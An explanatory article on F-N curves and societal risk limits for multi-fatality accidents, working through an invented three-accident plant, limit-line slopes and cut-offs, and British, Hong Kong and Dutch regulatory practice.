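# Societal Risk Criteria and F-N Curves for Accidents with Many Deaths

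## What an F-N curve shows and how it is built

An F-N curve is a graph that shows how often a hazardous activity is likely to kill many people at once. The horizontal axis is the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. Engineers draw these curves for chemical plants, dams, railways and flood defences. Some regulators compare the curve with a limit line, which marks the highest frequency they will accept, or accept without special justification, at each value of N.

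The curve shows societal risk, the risk that one event kills many people, whoever they are. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills one given person, or a person at a given place. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses both. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) places societal risk within a wider class of "societal concerns", which arise when an accident could make the public lose trust in the responsible institutions.

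### Why a limit on each person's risk is not enough

An analyst calculates individual risk by multiplying the yearly probability of an accident by the probability that the person dies if it happens, as TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook chapter, explains. Planners usually calculate it for an imaginary person who stands unprotected at one spot all year. The result is then a property of the place, so they can map contours of equal risk around a plant. Dutch authorities refuse permits for new houses inside the contour of one in a million a year. The contours are the same whether the land is empty or crowded, as the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009) points out.

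Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, compare risk contours with the area a single accident affects, which can be very different. A toxic cloud may drift far beyond the contour. Each person living there faces a small risk because the cloud will seldom drift in their direction, but when it does, it may kill everyone in its path.

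HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) puts the chance that lightning kills a given person at one in ten million a year. Suppose an accident at a plant has the same frequency and would kill the 300 people who live nearby. Each of them runs the same risk from the accident as from lightning, but lightning generally kills one person at a time, while the accident would kill all 300 at once. If the population of the same area grew to 3,000, each resident's individual risk would stay the same, but the accident would kill ten times as many people.

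A revised edition of the nuclear document (1992) gives the example of a hypothetical supermarket on a site where a permanent resident would face a risk of one in 100,000 a year. Someone who shops there for an hour a week bears less than a hundredth of that risk, but the shop is full of people all day, so a major accident would be a disaster. To account for this, HSE gave a shop with 100 people at peak times the same weight as ten homes when it advised on planning applications.

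A large total of deaths is not always a societal risk in this sense. TU Delft's textbook gives the example of a car with a technical fault that has a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone. With ten million such cars on the road, the fault kills about 100 people a year, and the public may well object, although no driver's risk has risen. But those deaths would occur in separate crashes, and nearly all of them would sit at the far left of an F-N curve. INERIS, the French industrial safety institute, uses a definition that requires at least N people to die simultaneously.

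### Adding up from the worst accident

To build an F-N curve, the analyst lists the possible accidents, assigns each one a yearly frequency and a number of deaths, and then adds up the frequencies, starting with the accident with the most deaths and working down.

| Deaths in the accident | Its own frequency (per year) | F: frequency of this many deaths or more | Its share of expected deaths per year |
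|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.101 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

A frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year means once in 10,000 years on average. Only the worst accident kills 300 people, so F(300) is its frequency, 10⁻⁷. Two accidents kill 30 or more, so F(30) is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷, or 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. All three kill at least 3, so F(3) is 1.101 × 10⁻⁴. Evans and Høj (2023) give the general rule in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. If accidents 1 to x are ordered from smallest to largest and accident i has frequency fᵢ, then F at the size of accident j is the sum of fᵢ from i = j to x.

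The plotted curve is a staircase. It stays level at 1.101 × 10⁻⁴ from one death to three, drops to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ until 30, then drops to 10⁻⁷ and ends at 300. Both axes are logarithmic because the values span such a wide range. On linear axes, the last step would be indistinguishable from zero, since it is about a thousandth of the height of the first.

Some authors define F as the frequency of *more than* N deaths instead of N or more, which changes its value at the edges of the steps. For the invented plant at N = 30, F drops from 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, about a hundredfold. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* warns that the letter F can also mislead, because statisticians use it for the probability that a quantity is at most some value, whereas the F-N curve shows the complement of that probability.

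A real plant has far more than three possible accidents. In quantitative risk analysis, engineers start from failure rates for components and for the people who run and maintain them. They work out how much gas, fuel or radioactive material each failure would release and how it would spread in different weather. Then they count the people within reach, indoors and outdoors. One burst pipe therefore leads to many scenarios, depending on the wind and who is nearby. *Societal Risk Assessment* (Pattenden, 2011) covers military explosives stores, which are hard to analyse because there are many possible explosions and many groups of people, and both change over time. Pattenden's method divides the period into parts to account for these changes.

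Adding frequencies also assumes that the accidents happen separately. When several areas flood in one storm, their deaths belong to a single larger event, further to the right on the graph. Jonkman and colleagues assumed separate floods when they added the curves for all the Dutch dike rings (areas enclosed by flood defences and high ground) to get one national curve, but they note that this is only a first approximation. The 1953 flood breached defences at about 140 places in roughly ten of today's dike rings.

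A cumulative curve is easy to confuse with a plot of separate scenarios, which shows each accident as a point at its own frequency. Many industries use a coarser version of that plot called a risk matrix, a table of likelihood classes against severity classes. Both help engineers decide which accident to work on first, but they generally do not add the accidents up. Suppose an analyst splits the 30-death accident into ten variants, one for each of ten wind directions, each with a frequency of 10⁻⁶. Each new point on the scenario plot is ten times lower than the old one, so the plant looks safer although nothing about it has changed. On the cumulative curve, F(30) stays at 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ because the ten frequencies are added together.

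### Expected deaths

Multiply each accident's frequency by its deaths, add the results, and the invented plant causes 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths per year, or about one death in 1,600 years. This is a long-run average, which British guidance calls potential loss of life. One can also read it off the F-N curve, because expected deaths equal the sum of F(N) over every N from 1 upwards:

- from N = 1 to 3, three terms of 1.101 × 10⁻⁴ make 3.303 × 10⁻⁴;
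- from N = 4 to 30, twenty-seven terms of 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ make 2.727 × 10⁻⁴;
- from N = 31 to 300, 270 terms of 10⁻⁷ make 0.27 × 10⁻⁴.

The total is again 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ because the sum includes each accident's frequency once for every death it causes. An accident that kills 30 people, for example, counts towards every value from F(1) to F(30).

Adding up the individual risks gives the same total. Suppose that the 3 people killed in the plant's smallest accident would also die in the two larger ones, and that the 30 killed in the middle one would also die in the largest. The nearest 3 people then each face a risk of 1.101 × 10⁻⁴ a year, the next 27 face 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, and the outer 270 face 10⁻⁷. Over all 300 people, these risks add up to 6.3 × 10⁻⁴. If the accidents struck different groups, the individual risks would change but their sum would not. For a workplace where everyone faces the same risk,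 *Risk metrics*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the sum as the number of people times the individual risk.

A single total of expected deaths doesn't show how many come from small accidents and how many from large ones. The invented plant's 3-death and 30-death accidents each contribute 3 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year, but nobody could tell from the total which, if either, dominates. The F-N curve distinguishes them, but its logarithmic axes distort areas. The stretch from 30 to 300 deaths takes up about 40% of the width of the invented plant's curve but accounts for about 4% of the plant's expected deaths.

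### Curves from records and curves from calculation

Where accidents are common enough, an analyst can draw the curve from historical records by counting the events that killed N or more people and dividing by the number of years observed. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* does this for 1967 to 2001 to compare rail, road and air accidents. In the nuclear document, HSE counted about one chemical accident with 100 or more deaths every four years worldwide.

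Historical data are sparse for rare accidents. Evans (2020) used 53 years of data in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*. By the end of 2019 Britain had gone twelve calendar years without a fatal train collision, derailment or overrun, but he still estimated their mean frequency at 0.17 a year, down from 0.20 two years earlier. For larger accidents, analysts sometimes use data from elsewhere. HSE scaled down worldwide data to estimate that an aircraft crash killing 500 or more people in Britain, which had never happened, had a chance of about one in 1,000 a year. No existing record is long enough to confirm the invented plant's frequency of 10⁻⁷. That part of a curve has to come from quantitative risk analysis, which has uncertain inputs.

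Sometimes the analyst assumes the shape of the curve. For each Dutch dike ring, Jonkman and colleagues had the yearly probability of a flood and the average number of deaths per flood. They assumed that frequency falls exponentially as the death toll rises, which matched the three areas with detailed estimates fairly well. For IJsselmonde, near Rotterdam, a flood probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year and an average of 1,341 deaths give a frequency of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year for floods that kill 1,000 people or more.

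### What the curve leaves out

An F-N curve normally counts only deaths. The dioxin that escaped at Seveso in Italy in 1976 may have harmed the health of many people, but it is not known to have killed anyone, so the accident would not appear on the graph. The curve also leaves out lost land, evacuation and political upheaval. Engineers can draw a similar but separate curve for damage measured in euros.

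An F-N curve includes deaths that occur years after the accident only if the analyst decides to count them. This choice matters most for nuclear accidents, where most of the victims would die of cancer decades after the release. HSE estimated that such a death typically takes away about 15 years of life, compared with 35 for a death in an ordinary accident, and suggested that analysts could weight late deaths by 15/35, or about 0.43. Counting every death equally therefore makes a nuclear accident look worse, relative to a fire or an explosion, than counting lost years of life would.

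The graph also does not distinguish between the people who die. A child counts the same as an elderly person, and HSE noted in 2001 that there were no generally agreed weights for treating them differently. Analysts differ on whether to include a plant's own workers. If the 3 people nearest the invented plant were employees and the analyst counted only the neighbours, the smallest accident would not appear on the curve and expected deaths would fall by more than half, to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The curve leaves out the benefits of the activity too, so a plant that supplies a city's drinking water treatment can have the same curve as one that makes a product of little value.

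### Three regions of risk

In its 1988 nuclear document, HSE proposed tests for deciding what to do about a measured risk, and compared them to the tests people use in daily life. Some risks are so great that society should refuse them, and some are so small that no further precaution is necessary. People will tolerate the risks in between for the sake of a benefit, provided that the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE uses "tolerate" to mean living with a risk while keeping it under review, which is less than accepting it.

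The 1992 edition of the nuclear document defined three regions of risk to match these tests: unacceptable (often called intolerable), tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE's 2001 document extended the framework beyond the nuclear industry. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, set out what its inspectors of major chemical sites should require from operators in each region when judging individual risk. In the unacceptable region, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the tolerable region, it must make a specific case that it has done everything reasonably practicable, and the higher the risk, the more thorough the case must be. In the broadly acceptable region, it can rely on up-to-date codes, standards and good practice. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework onto its website and did not intend to change the principles.

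For individual risk, HSE set the lower boundary at a one in a million chance of death a year. It set the upper boundary at one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The outer 270 people around the invented plant each face a risk of 10⁻⁷, which is well inside the broadly acceptable region, but their deaths would raise an accident's toll from 30 to 300. To judge that accident, a regulator needs an upper line on the F-N graph, above which the frequency of N or more deaths is intolerable, and a lower line, below which it is broadly acceptable.

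## How a limit line is defined and how its height is chosen

Regulators usually write the upper and the lower line with the same formula:

F(N) ≤ C/N^α

C, the highest yearly frequency allowed for accidents that kill one or more people, sets the height of the line. The slope, α, sets how fast the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. When the number of deaths rises tenfold, the limit falls tenfold if α is 1 and a hundredfold if α is 2. The line is straight on logarithmic axes because log F = log C − α log N. TU Delft adds cut-offs, where the line stops following the formula.

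Many lines start above one death. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015) compares the limits of many industries for the European Maritime Safety Agency. It lists the Dutch line for industrial sites as 10⁻³/N², starting at 10 deaths, where the limit is 10⁻⁵ a year. Its C of 10⁻³ is the height the line would reach if it were extended back to one death. A regulator can also fix a line by choosing a slope and any one point on it. Britain's point is 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, and a line of slope 1 through that point has C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01.

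### Two limits for the same plant

The invented plant from the previous section has three possible accidents, which kill 3, 30 and 300 people. Its curve is a staircase, so it only needs to be checked against the limit at the right-hand end of each step, where the limit is lowest for that step and the curve has not yet dropped.

| Deaths (N) | The plant's F(N) | Limit 0.01/N | Limit 10⁻³/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
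| 3 | 1.101 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 300 | 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |

The plant passes the 0.01/N limit by a factor of at least 30 at every step. Under the 10⁻³/N² limit, it only just passes at 3 deaths. Its curve is above that limit from 10 deaths to 30, below it from 31 to 100, and above it again from 101 to 300. It exceeds the limit about ninefold at 30 and at 300 deaths.

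The two lines differ in height as well as slope, but the plant fails the steeper one because of its slope. The plant would meet a limit of 10⁻³/N, which has the same C as the steeper line. Its frequencies would be about a third of that limit at 3 and 30 deaths and 3% of it at 300.

To comply with 10⁻³/N², the operator could make the two larger accidents about nine times rarer, which would cut the plant's expected deaths from 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The operator could instead keep the frequencies the same and reduce the number of people within reach of the accidents until the middle one killed no more than 9 and the largest no more than 100.

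### How many deaths a line allows in total

Expected deaths per year equal the sum of F(N) over every N. A plant therefore reaches the highest total that a limit line allows when its curve follows the line exactly up to Nmax, the largest number of deaths an accident there could cause.

At slope 1 this total is C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/Nmax), which is close to C(ln Nmax + 0.58). It grows without limit as the largest possible accident gets larger, and each tenfold increase in Nmax adds about 2.3C. At slope 2 the total is C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds about 1.64C, however large the worst accident is.

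| Largest possible accident (deaths) | Most expected deaths per year, slope 1 | Most expected deaths per year, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93C | 1.55C |
| 100 | 5.19C | 1.63C |
| 1,000 | 7.49C | 1.64C |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39C | 1.64C |

With a limit of 0.01/N and a worst accident of 1,000 deaths, a plant could cause up to 0.075 expected deaths a year, or one death in about 13 years. With a limit of 10⁻³/N², the maximum is 1.64 × 10⁻³ a year, or one death in about 600 years. The invented plant's total is well below even that, but the plant still fails because the line limits each size of accident separately and too many of the plant's expected deaths come from large accidents.

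The slope also affects how expected deaths are divided between small and large accidents. If a plant follows its limit line exactly up to 1,000 deaths, accidents that kill more than 100 people account for about 44% of its expected deaths with a slope of 1 and about 1% with a slope of 2.

### Why engineers call slope 1 neutral

TU Delft calls a line of slope 1 "risk neutral" because it gives equal weight to the frequency and the number of deaths. If a plant has only one possible accident, which kills N people and has a frequency on the line C/N, the expected deaths per year are N × C/N = C, whatever the value of N. For example, a plant that kills one person every 100 years and a plant that kills 100 people every 10,000 years are both on the line 0.01/N.

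At slope 2, the same calculation gives N × C/N², or C/N, so accidents that kill 100 people are allowed only a hundredth of the expected deaths allowed for accidents that kill one. This is called scale aversion. Whether it is justified is a separate question, and a government may answer it differently for different hazards. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, points out that the Dutch used a scale-averse line for industrial sites but counted every death equally in cost-benefit analyses for flood defences.

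Calling a line of slope 1 "neutral" is imprecise when a plant has more than one possible accident. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would compare plants by their totals, which the line does not do. Under the limit 0.01/N, a plant whose only possible accident kills one person and happens once every 50 years on average fails, with 0.02 expected deaths a year. A plant whose F-N curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths passes, with almost four times as many expected deaths.

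The label also depends on the curve being cumulative. Along a line of slope 1, the frequency of accidents that kill *exactly* N people is C/N − C/(N + 1), or about C/N². For C = 0.01, it is 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year for exactly 10 deaths and 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ for exactly 100, roughly a hundredfold drop. An analyst who plotted these frequencies would see a slope of about 2 and could mistake a neutral limit for an averse one. Accidents with exactly 100 deaths also contribute far fewer expected deaths than accidents with exactly 10. The contributions are about equal only if one groups the accidents into tenfold bands. Accidents that kill 10 to 99 people together contribute about 2.3C, as do those that kill 100 to 999.

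### Cut-offs and the Hong Kong line

A line of slope 1 does not limit the total, so a regulator may want to end the line at a chosen number of deaths, with a vertical cut-off, or at a chosen frequency, with a horizontal one.

Hong Kong's upper line for hazardous installations is 10⁻³/N, and its lower line is 10⁻⁵/N. The Hong Kong Planning Department's guidelines add a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths, which runs down to a frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year, or once in a billion years. The limit therefore drops from 10⁻⁶ a year for 1,000 deaths to 10⁻⁹ for 1,001. This comes close to a ban on accidents with more than 1,000 deaths, but an installation can still pass if their combined frequency is below 10⁻⁹. *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020), written by officials of the city's environmental regulator, describes such a frequency as "effectively non-credible".

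The invented plant would fall between Hong Kong's two lines at all three of its accident sizes, so its operator would have to reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable. If developers built tower blocks nearby, so that the worst accident would kill 1,200 people instead of 300, the plant would fail. The accident's frequency of 10⁻⁷ would still be well below 10⁻³/1,200, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, but it would be a hundred times the cut-off frequency.

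The government had this kind of case in mind. Hong Kong had 6,880 people per square kilometre of land in 2019, and only about a quarter of its land is built up because of its steep hills. Hung and Lee explain that the cut-off keeps hazardous installations away from crowded areas and new housing away from existing installations. The interim guidelines of 1990 already included the cut-off, but they had no middle region and covered existing installations only if they expanded. The current guidelines, from 1993, cover existing installations as well.

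At a frequency as low as 10⁻⁹, it is also unclear which accidents an analyst may leave out as too unlikely. A Hong Kong dispute over a fuel depot for the airport was about this question, although the depot was not one of the sites the city classes as potentially hazardous installations. The risk assessment mentioned the sudden loss of a whole tank of aviation fuel, which could have killed people at a nearby steel mill, but the analysts judged this so unlikely that they did not calculate the risk. The mill's owner went to court, and in 2006 the Court of Final Appeal quashed the depot's environmental permit.

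### How far apart the limits are

The table compares upper lines from several countries. The Swiss line comes from the U.S. Federal Railroad Administration's survey *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), and the others come from Spouge and Skjong.

| Where the line applies | Upper line | Limit at 10 deaths (per year) | Limit at 1,000 deaths (per year) |
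|---|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous goods, UK | 0.1/N | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Road tunnels, Denmark | 0.4/N² | 4 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous installations, Hong Kong | 10⁻³/N | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Industrial sites, Flanders | 10⁻²/N² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Industrial sites, Netherlands | 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Industrial sites and road tunnels, Switzerland | 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

The strictest and most lenient limits differ by a factor of 1,000 at 10 deaths and by a factor of 100,000 at 1,000 deaths. The gap widens because the limit lines have different slopes. For example, Hong Kong and Flanders have the same limit at 10 deaths, but the Flemish limit is 100 times lower at 1,000 deaths.

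*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American survey for a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year at 1,000 deaths. These frequencies are lower than those in the table because they are the ones regulators find acceptable, which means the lower line where there are two. The top of the range, 10⁻⁶, is the paper's figure for British transport. But the British lower line is 10⁻⁴/N, which gives 10⁻⁷ at 1,000 deaths, so the range probably spans a factor of 10,000 rather than 100,000.

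Some of these differences exist because the lines apply to different things. The British line covers a community near a road, railway or port, while the Swiss one covers a single installation or 100 metres of tunnel. The Dutch line for transporting dangerous goods is 10⁻²/N² for each kilometre of route, so 100 metres of road has the same limit as a whole factory.

The Federal Railroad Administration survey argues against limits per kilometre. Suppose that two routes each have a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, and that the limit is 10⁻⁴ a year per kilometre. A 10-kilometre route would average 5 × 10⁻⁵ per kilometre and pass, while a 2-kilometre route would average 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and fail, although both are equally likely to have such an accident. The survey therefore recommends one limit for the whole route.

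But a fixed limit for the whole activity has the opposite problem. Spouge and Skjong note that using the same line for large and small passenger ships would be too strict for the large ships and too lenient for the small ones. Shipping companies might then replace one large ship with several small ones, which could increase the total risk.

### Setting the height from accident records and accepted risks

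The Federal Railroad Administration survey describes several ways to choose a limit. A regulator can use the activity's own accident record, which has the advantage that the public already lives with that risk, but a new technology has no record. It can compare the activity with other industries or with the risks of daily life, although somebody has to decide which comparison is fair. It can also weigh costs against benefits, which the survey rejects for gas transport because it would mean putting a money value on a life. According to the survey, no mathematical model can determine what level of risk is acceptable.

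Spouge and Skjong derived a value of C for a passenger ship limit line by comparing ships with airlines. They did not use the record of ship accidents, because a few very large disasters make the long-term average hard to estimate. They assumed that it is acceptable for a ship to cause as many deaths per dollar of revenue as an airline does.

In 2012, aircraft accidents killed 414 people worldwide and airlines earned about $560 billion from passengers, or roughly 0.73 deaths per billion dollars. At that rate, a ferry that carries 1,000 passengers and earns about $50 million a year from tickets would have about 0.037 expected deaths a year. Spouge and Skjong chose a line with a slope of 1. By the sum earlier in this section, such a line allows 7.49C expected deaths a year if it runs up to 1,000 deaths, so C is 0.037 divided by 7.49, or about 5 × 10⁻³. They put the upper line ten times higher,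 at 0.05/N, and the lower line ten times lower, at 5 × 10⁻⁴/N.

The method makes C grow with the value of the activity, so a ship with twice as many passengers gets a limit about twice as high. But several of the inputs are matters of choice, including the factor of ten on either side, which is not derived from the airline data. The choice of year also matters, because airline deaths were much lower in 2013 and much higher in 2014. An older version of the calculation used data from 1990 to 1994, when airlines caused about seven times as many deaths per dollar. The line for a ship of a given size hardly changed between the two versions, because the newer one also used an estimate of ticket revenue per passenger that was about six times as high.

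Koessler and colleagues found that regulators generally seem to have reviewed the limits of other industries or countries and copied them. The American survey took a similar approach for natural gas carried by rail. It recommended an upper line of 10⁻³/N and a lower line of 10⁻⁵/N, both taken from a fire-safety standard for gas plants, and noted that these were in the middle of the range it had found.

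A limit line copied from one activity may not suit another. When the Dutch authorities tried to apply their industrial line to the area around Schiphol airport, the airport's risk exceeded it by a wide margin. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the line was unsuitable for an airport, and that the result did not show the airport to be unacceptable. Their conclusion is reasonable because an airport contributes much more to society than a typical chemical plant, but the authorities then needed another basis for setting the airport's limit.

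### Dividing a national budget

The Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, TAW, started from the country as a whole. It reasoned that many local risks, each seemingly acceptable where it was, could add up to a national total that society would not accept. According to Spouge and Skjong, however, British advisers on dangerous substances saw no fundamental limit to the national total, provided that the benefits were large and the risks did not fall too heavily on particular people or communities.

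For each activity, TAW proposed this national limit:

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

In this rule, N is the number of people the activity kills across the country in a year, E(N) is its expected value, and σ(N) is its standard deviation, which measures how much N varies from year to year. The committee set k at 3 to give this variation heavy weight. The policy factor β is higher for activities that people choose and benefit from. TU Delft lists values of 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for living near a factory. The committee based these values on accident statistics, assuming that society has decided to accept the risks it currently has.

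The standard deviation makes the rule stricter for large accidents than for small ones with the same expected deaths. If an accident has a yearly probability p and kills exactly N people, then σ = N√(p(1 − p)). TU Delft compares a system that kills one person with probability 0.01 a year and one that kills 100 people with probability 0.0001 a year. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1.0 for the second. (The textbook's variance formula has N where it should have N², and the 0.0099 it prints as the first system's standard deviation is the variance.) With k = 3, the left side of the rule is about 0.31 for the small accident and 3.01 for the large one.

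To get a limit for a single site, suppose the country has Nₐ independent sites, each with one possible accident that has probability p and kills N people.

1. Expected deaths across the country are Nₐ × p × N.
2. The variances of independent sites add up, so the national standard deviation is √Nₐ × N√p, if p is small.
3. For rare accidents the standard deviation is much larger than the expected deaths, which can therefore be ignored. The rule becomes k × √Nₐ × N√p ≤ 100β.
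4. Dividing by k√Nₐ × N and squaring both sides gives p ≤ (100β/(k√Nₐ))²/N².

This is a limit line with slope 2 and C = (100β/(k√Nₐ))². With β = 0.03, k = 3 and Nₐ = 1,000 sites, the fraction is 3/(3 × 31.6), or 0.0316, and C is its square, 10⁻³. This gives the Dutch line for industrial sites, 10⁻³/N².

The slope of 2 comes entirely from the standard deviation. If k were 0, the rule would limit only expected deaths, and each site would have to meet p ≤ (100β/Nₐ)/N. That is a line of slope 1, with C = 3 × 10⁻³ for the same values of β and Nₐ.

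Ignoring expected deaths in the third step makes little difference at 10 deaths or more, where the Dutch line applies. If all 1,000 sites were exactly on the line and each accident killed 10 people, the left side of the rule would be 3.1, compared with a budget of 3. If each accident killed one person, it would be 4.

The derivation makes the Dutch line look less arbitrary, but the result depends on the choice of β. The value used, 0.03, is three times the one TU Delft lists for factories. With 0.01, C would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the line would be nine times stricter. The calculation shows which assumptions are consistent with the Dutch line, but other plausible assumptions would have produced a different one. If the number of sites doubled, C would also halve, and every existing site would have to become safer although nothing about it had changed.

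The sites must also be independent, which is doubtful for floods. TU Delft works through an example with 100 dike rings and β = 0.1, which gives C = 0.11. If a single storm flooded all 100, their standard deviations would add directly, and C would have to be a hundred times lower to keep the total risk within the same limit.

Even the more lenient limit is far below the flood risk that Jonkman and colleagues estimated for IJsselmonde. At 1,000 deaths, a line of 0.11/N² allows a frequency of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and their estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ is about a thousand times higher. Whether to strengthen the dikes or raise the line depends partly on what stronger dikes would cost. For this reason, Jongejan argues against using the same societal limit for every hazard. He sees societal limits as a matter of efficiency and thinks they should ideally differ where the cost of reducing risk is far from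 the average.

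## The Dutch limit line for hazardous installations

The Dutch government first drew up the line 10⁻³/N² for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) as car fuel. It later applied the same line to all sites under the European Union's Seveso rules on major industrial accidents. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, a study of whether the approach would also suit flood policy, points out that these sites differ greatly in size and in the cost of reducing risk.

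### Chemical plants on scarce land

The Netherlands has little land, and its chemical plants stand close to homes. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history of the years 1970 to 1990, describes a debate in 1975 about letting supertankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam harbour. Some people predicted explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb, and the alarm created a demand for figures on how likely such an accident was. Dutch engineers already used probabilities to design flood defences. After the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, they began setting dike heights by choosing a maximum yearly probability that the water would reach the top, instead of building slightly higher than the last flood. The probability chosen for the coast at Hoek van Holland was 10⁻⁴.

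The chemical industry also had a run of bad accidents. Ale (2014), in *Better science does not make decisions easier*, recalls explosions in Britain and the Netherlands, bursting gas tanks in the United States, and ammonia releases in South Africa and Mexico. The Dutch environment ministry set up a trial risk analysis of six industrial sites in Rijnmond, the area around Rotterdam's port. Industry helped make the estimates realistic, but the sites' potential for disaster still came out high compared with the country's flood risk. The companies did not want this widely known, and the societal risk results stayed secret for about five years. By then the government had made it compulsory to calculate and publish such risks.

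The limits come from *Premises for Risk Management*, a 1989 policy paper annexed to the national environmental plan. (The flood study misprints the year as 1999.) The paper set a maximum individual risk of 10⁻⁶ a year and a societal limit line with a slope of 2. The government justified the slope by the public's aversion to accidents with many deaths.

### A binding limit and a reference value

The two numbers have had different legal force since 2004, when a decree made the individual limit legally binding. Authorities may not allow homes or schools where the individual risk exceeds 10⁻⁶ a year. *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, a 2026 draft decree from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, explains that for less vulnerable buildings the same number is a "standard value", which an authority may depart from if it gives reasons. Analysts count only deaths within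 24 hours of the accident.

The societal line is only a reference value. In 1993 the environment minister defined it as a value for authorities to weigh when deciding whether a development is acceptable, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording* (2026), the city's current policy rule. An authority may approve a plan that exceeds the line but must justify the decision. Under the 2004 decree, it also had to justify an increase in societal risk that stayed below the line, and the courts gradually clarified what a proper justification must contain. According to the flood study, a flexible rule avoids absurd results in unusual cases but makes each decision more work.

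Rotterdam's rule gives numerical reference values. Both lines start at 10 deaths because Dutch law defines societal risk as the probability that an accident kills 10 or more people.

| Deaths (N) | Hazardous installation (per year) | Transport route (per kilometre per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 or more | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 or more | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |

The invented plant from the earlier sections shows how the two tests work together. The 30 people nearest the plant each face a risk of at least 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times the individual limit, so an authority could not allow their homes there. The outer 270 people each face a risk of 10⁻⁷ a year and could stay. If the nearest 30 moved away, only the largest accident could still kill residents. It would kill 270 people and has a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year, about seven times the reference value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ for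 that many deaths. The authority could still grant a permit if it could explain why the plant was worth the risk.

### From calculation to decision

Under the rules that applied until 2024, the operator of a large site needed a quantitative risk analysis to get a permit, and a municipality needed one to plan new homes nearby. For small sites such as LPG stations, they could use a table of fixed distances instead.

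The law prescribed the software, SAFETI-NL, and a manual with the failure frequencies to use in it. In *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) explain that this was because an earlier comparison had found that consultants with different software got significantly different results for the same site. With a binding limit, the choice of consultant could decide whether anyone was allowed to build. The government selected SAFETI-NL in 2006 and made it compulsory in 2008. The manual also fixed the scenarios. For a storage tank there were three: the tank loses everything at once, it empties in ten minutes, or it leaks through a 10-millimetre hole.

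The software produced a map of individual risk contours and an F-N curve. The authority first checked that no homes or other vulnerable buildings lay inside the 10⁻⁶ contour, then compared the curve with the reference line. Finally, it weighed the benefits of the activity against the risk in a written justification.

Uijt de Haag and colleagues evaluated the method while working at RIVM, the public health institute that manages it. They found that operators and authorities argued less about results, and that inspectors could check a calculation by running the same files. But about 190 organisations held a licence for the software in 2010, for only about 250 analyses a year. Many users had little experience, and the quality of their analyses varied widely.

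### What the calculation says about safety

van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013), in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, were more critical. They wrote for the Hazardous Substances Council, a government advisory body, and tested the method on a tanker that delivers LPG to a filling station. In the worst case the tank bursts and the liquid gas boils off all at once, usually in a fireball. Engineers call this a BLEVE, a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion.

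The result depends heavily on the frequency of a BLEVE. At a station that sells 1,000 cubic metres a year, with a tanker that has no heat-resistant coating, the 10⁻⁶ contour lies 50 metres from the filling point. The contour moves out to 100 metres if a BLEVE is 50% more likely, and to 190 metres if it is ten times more likely.

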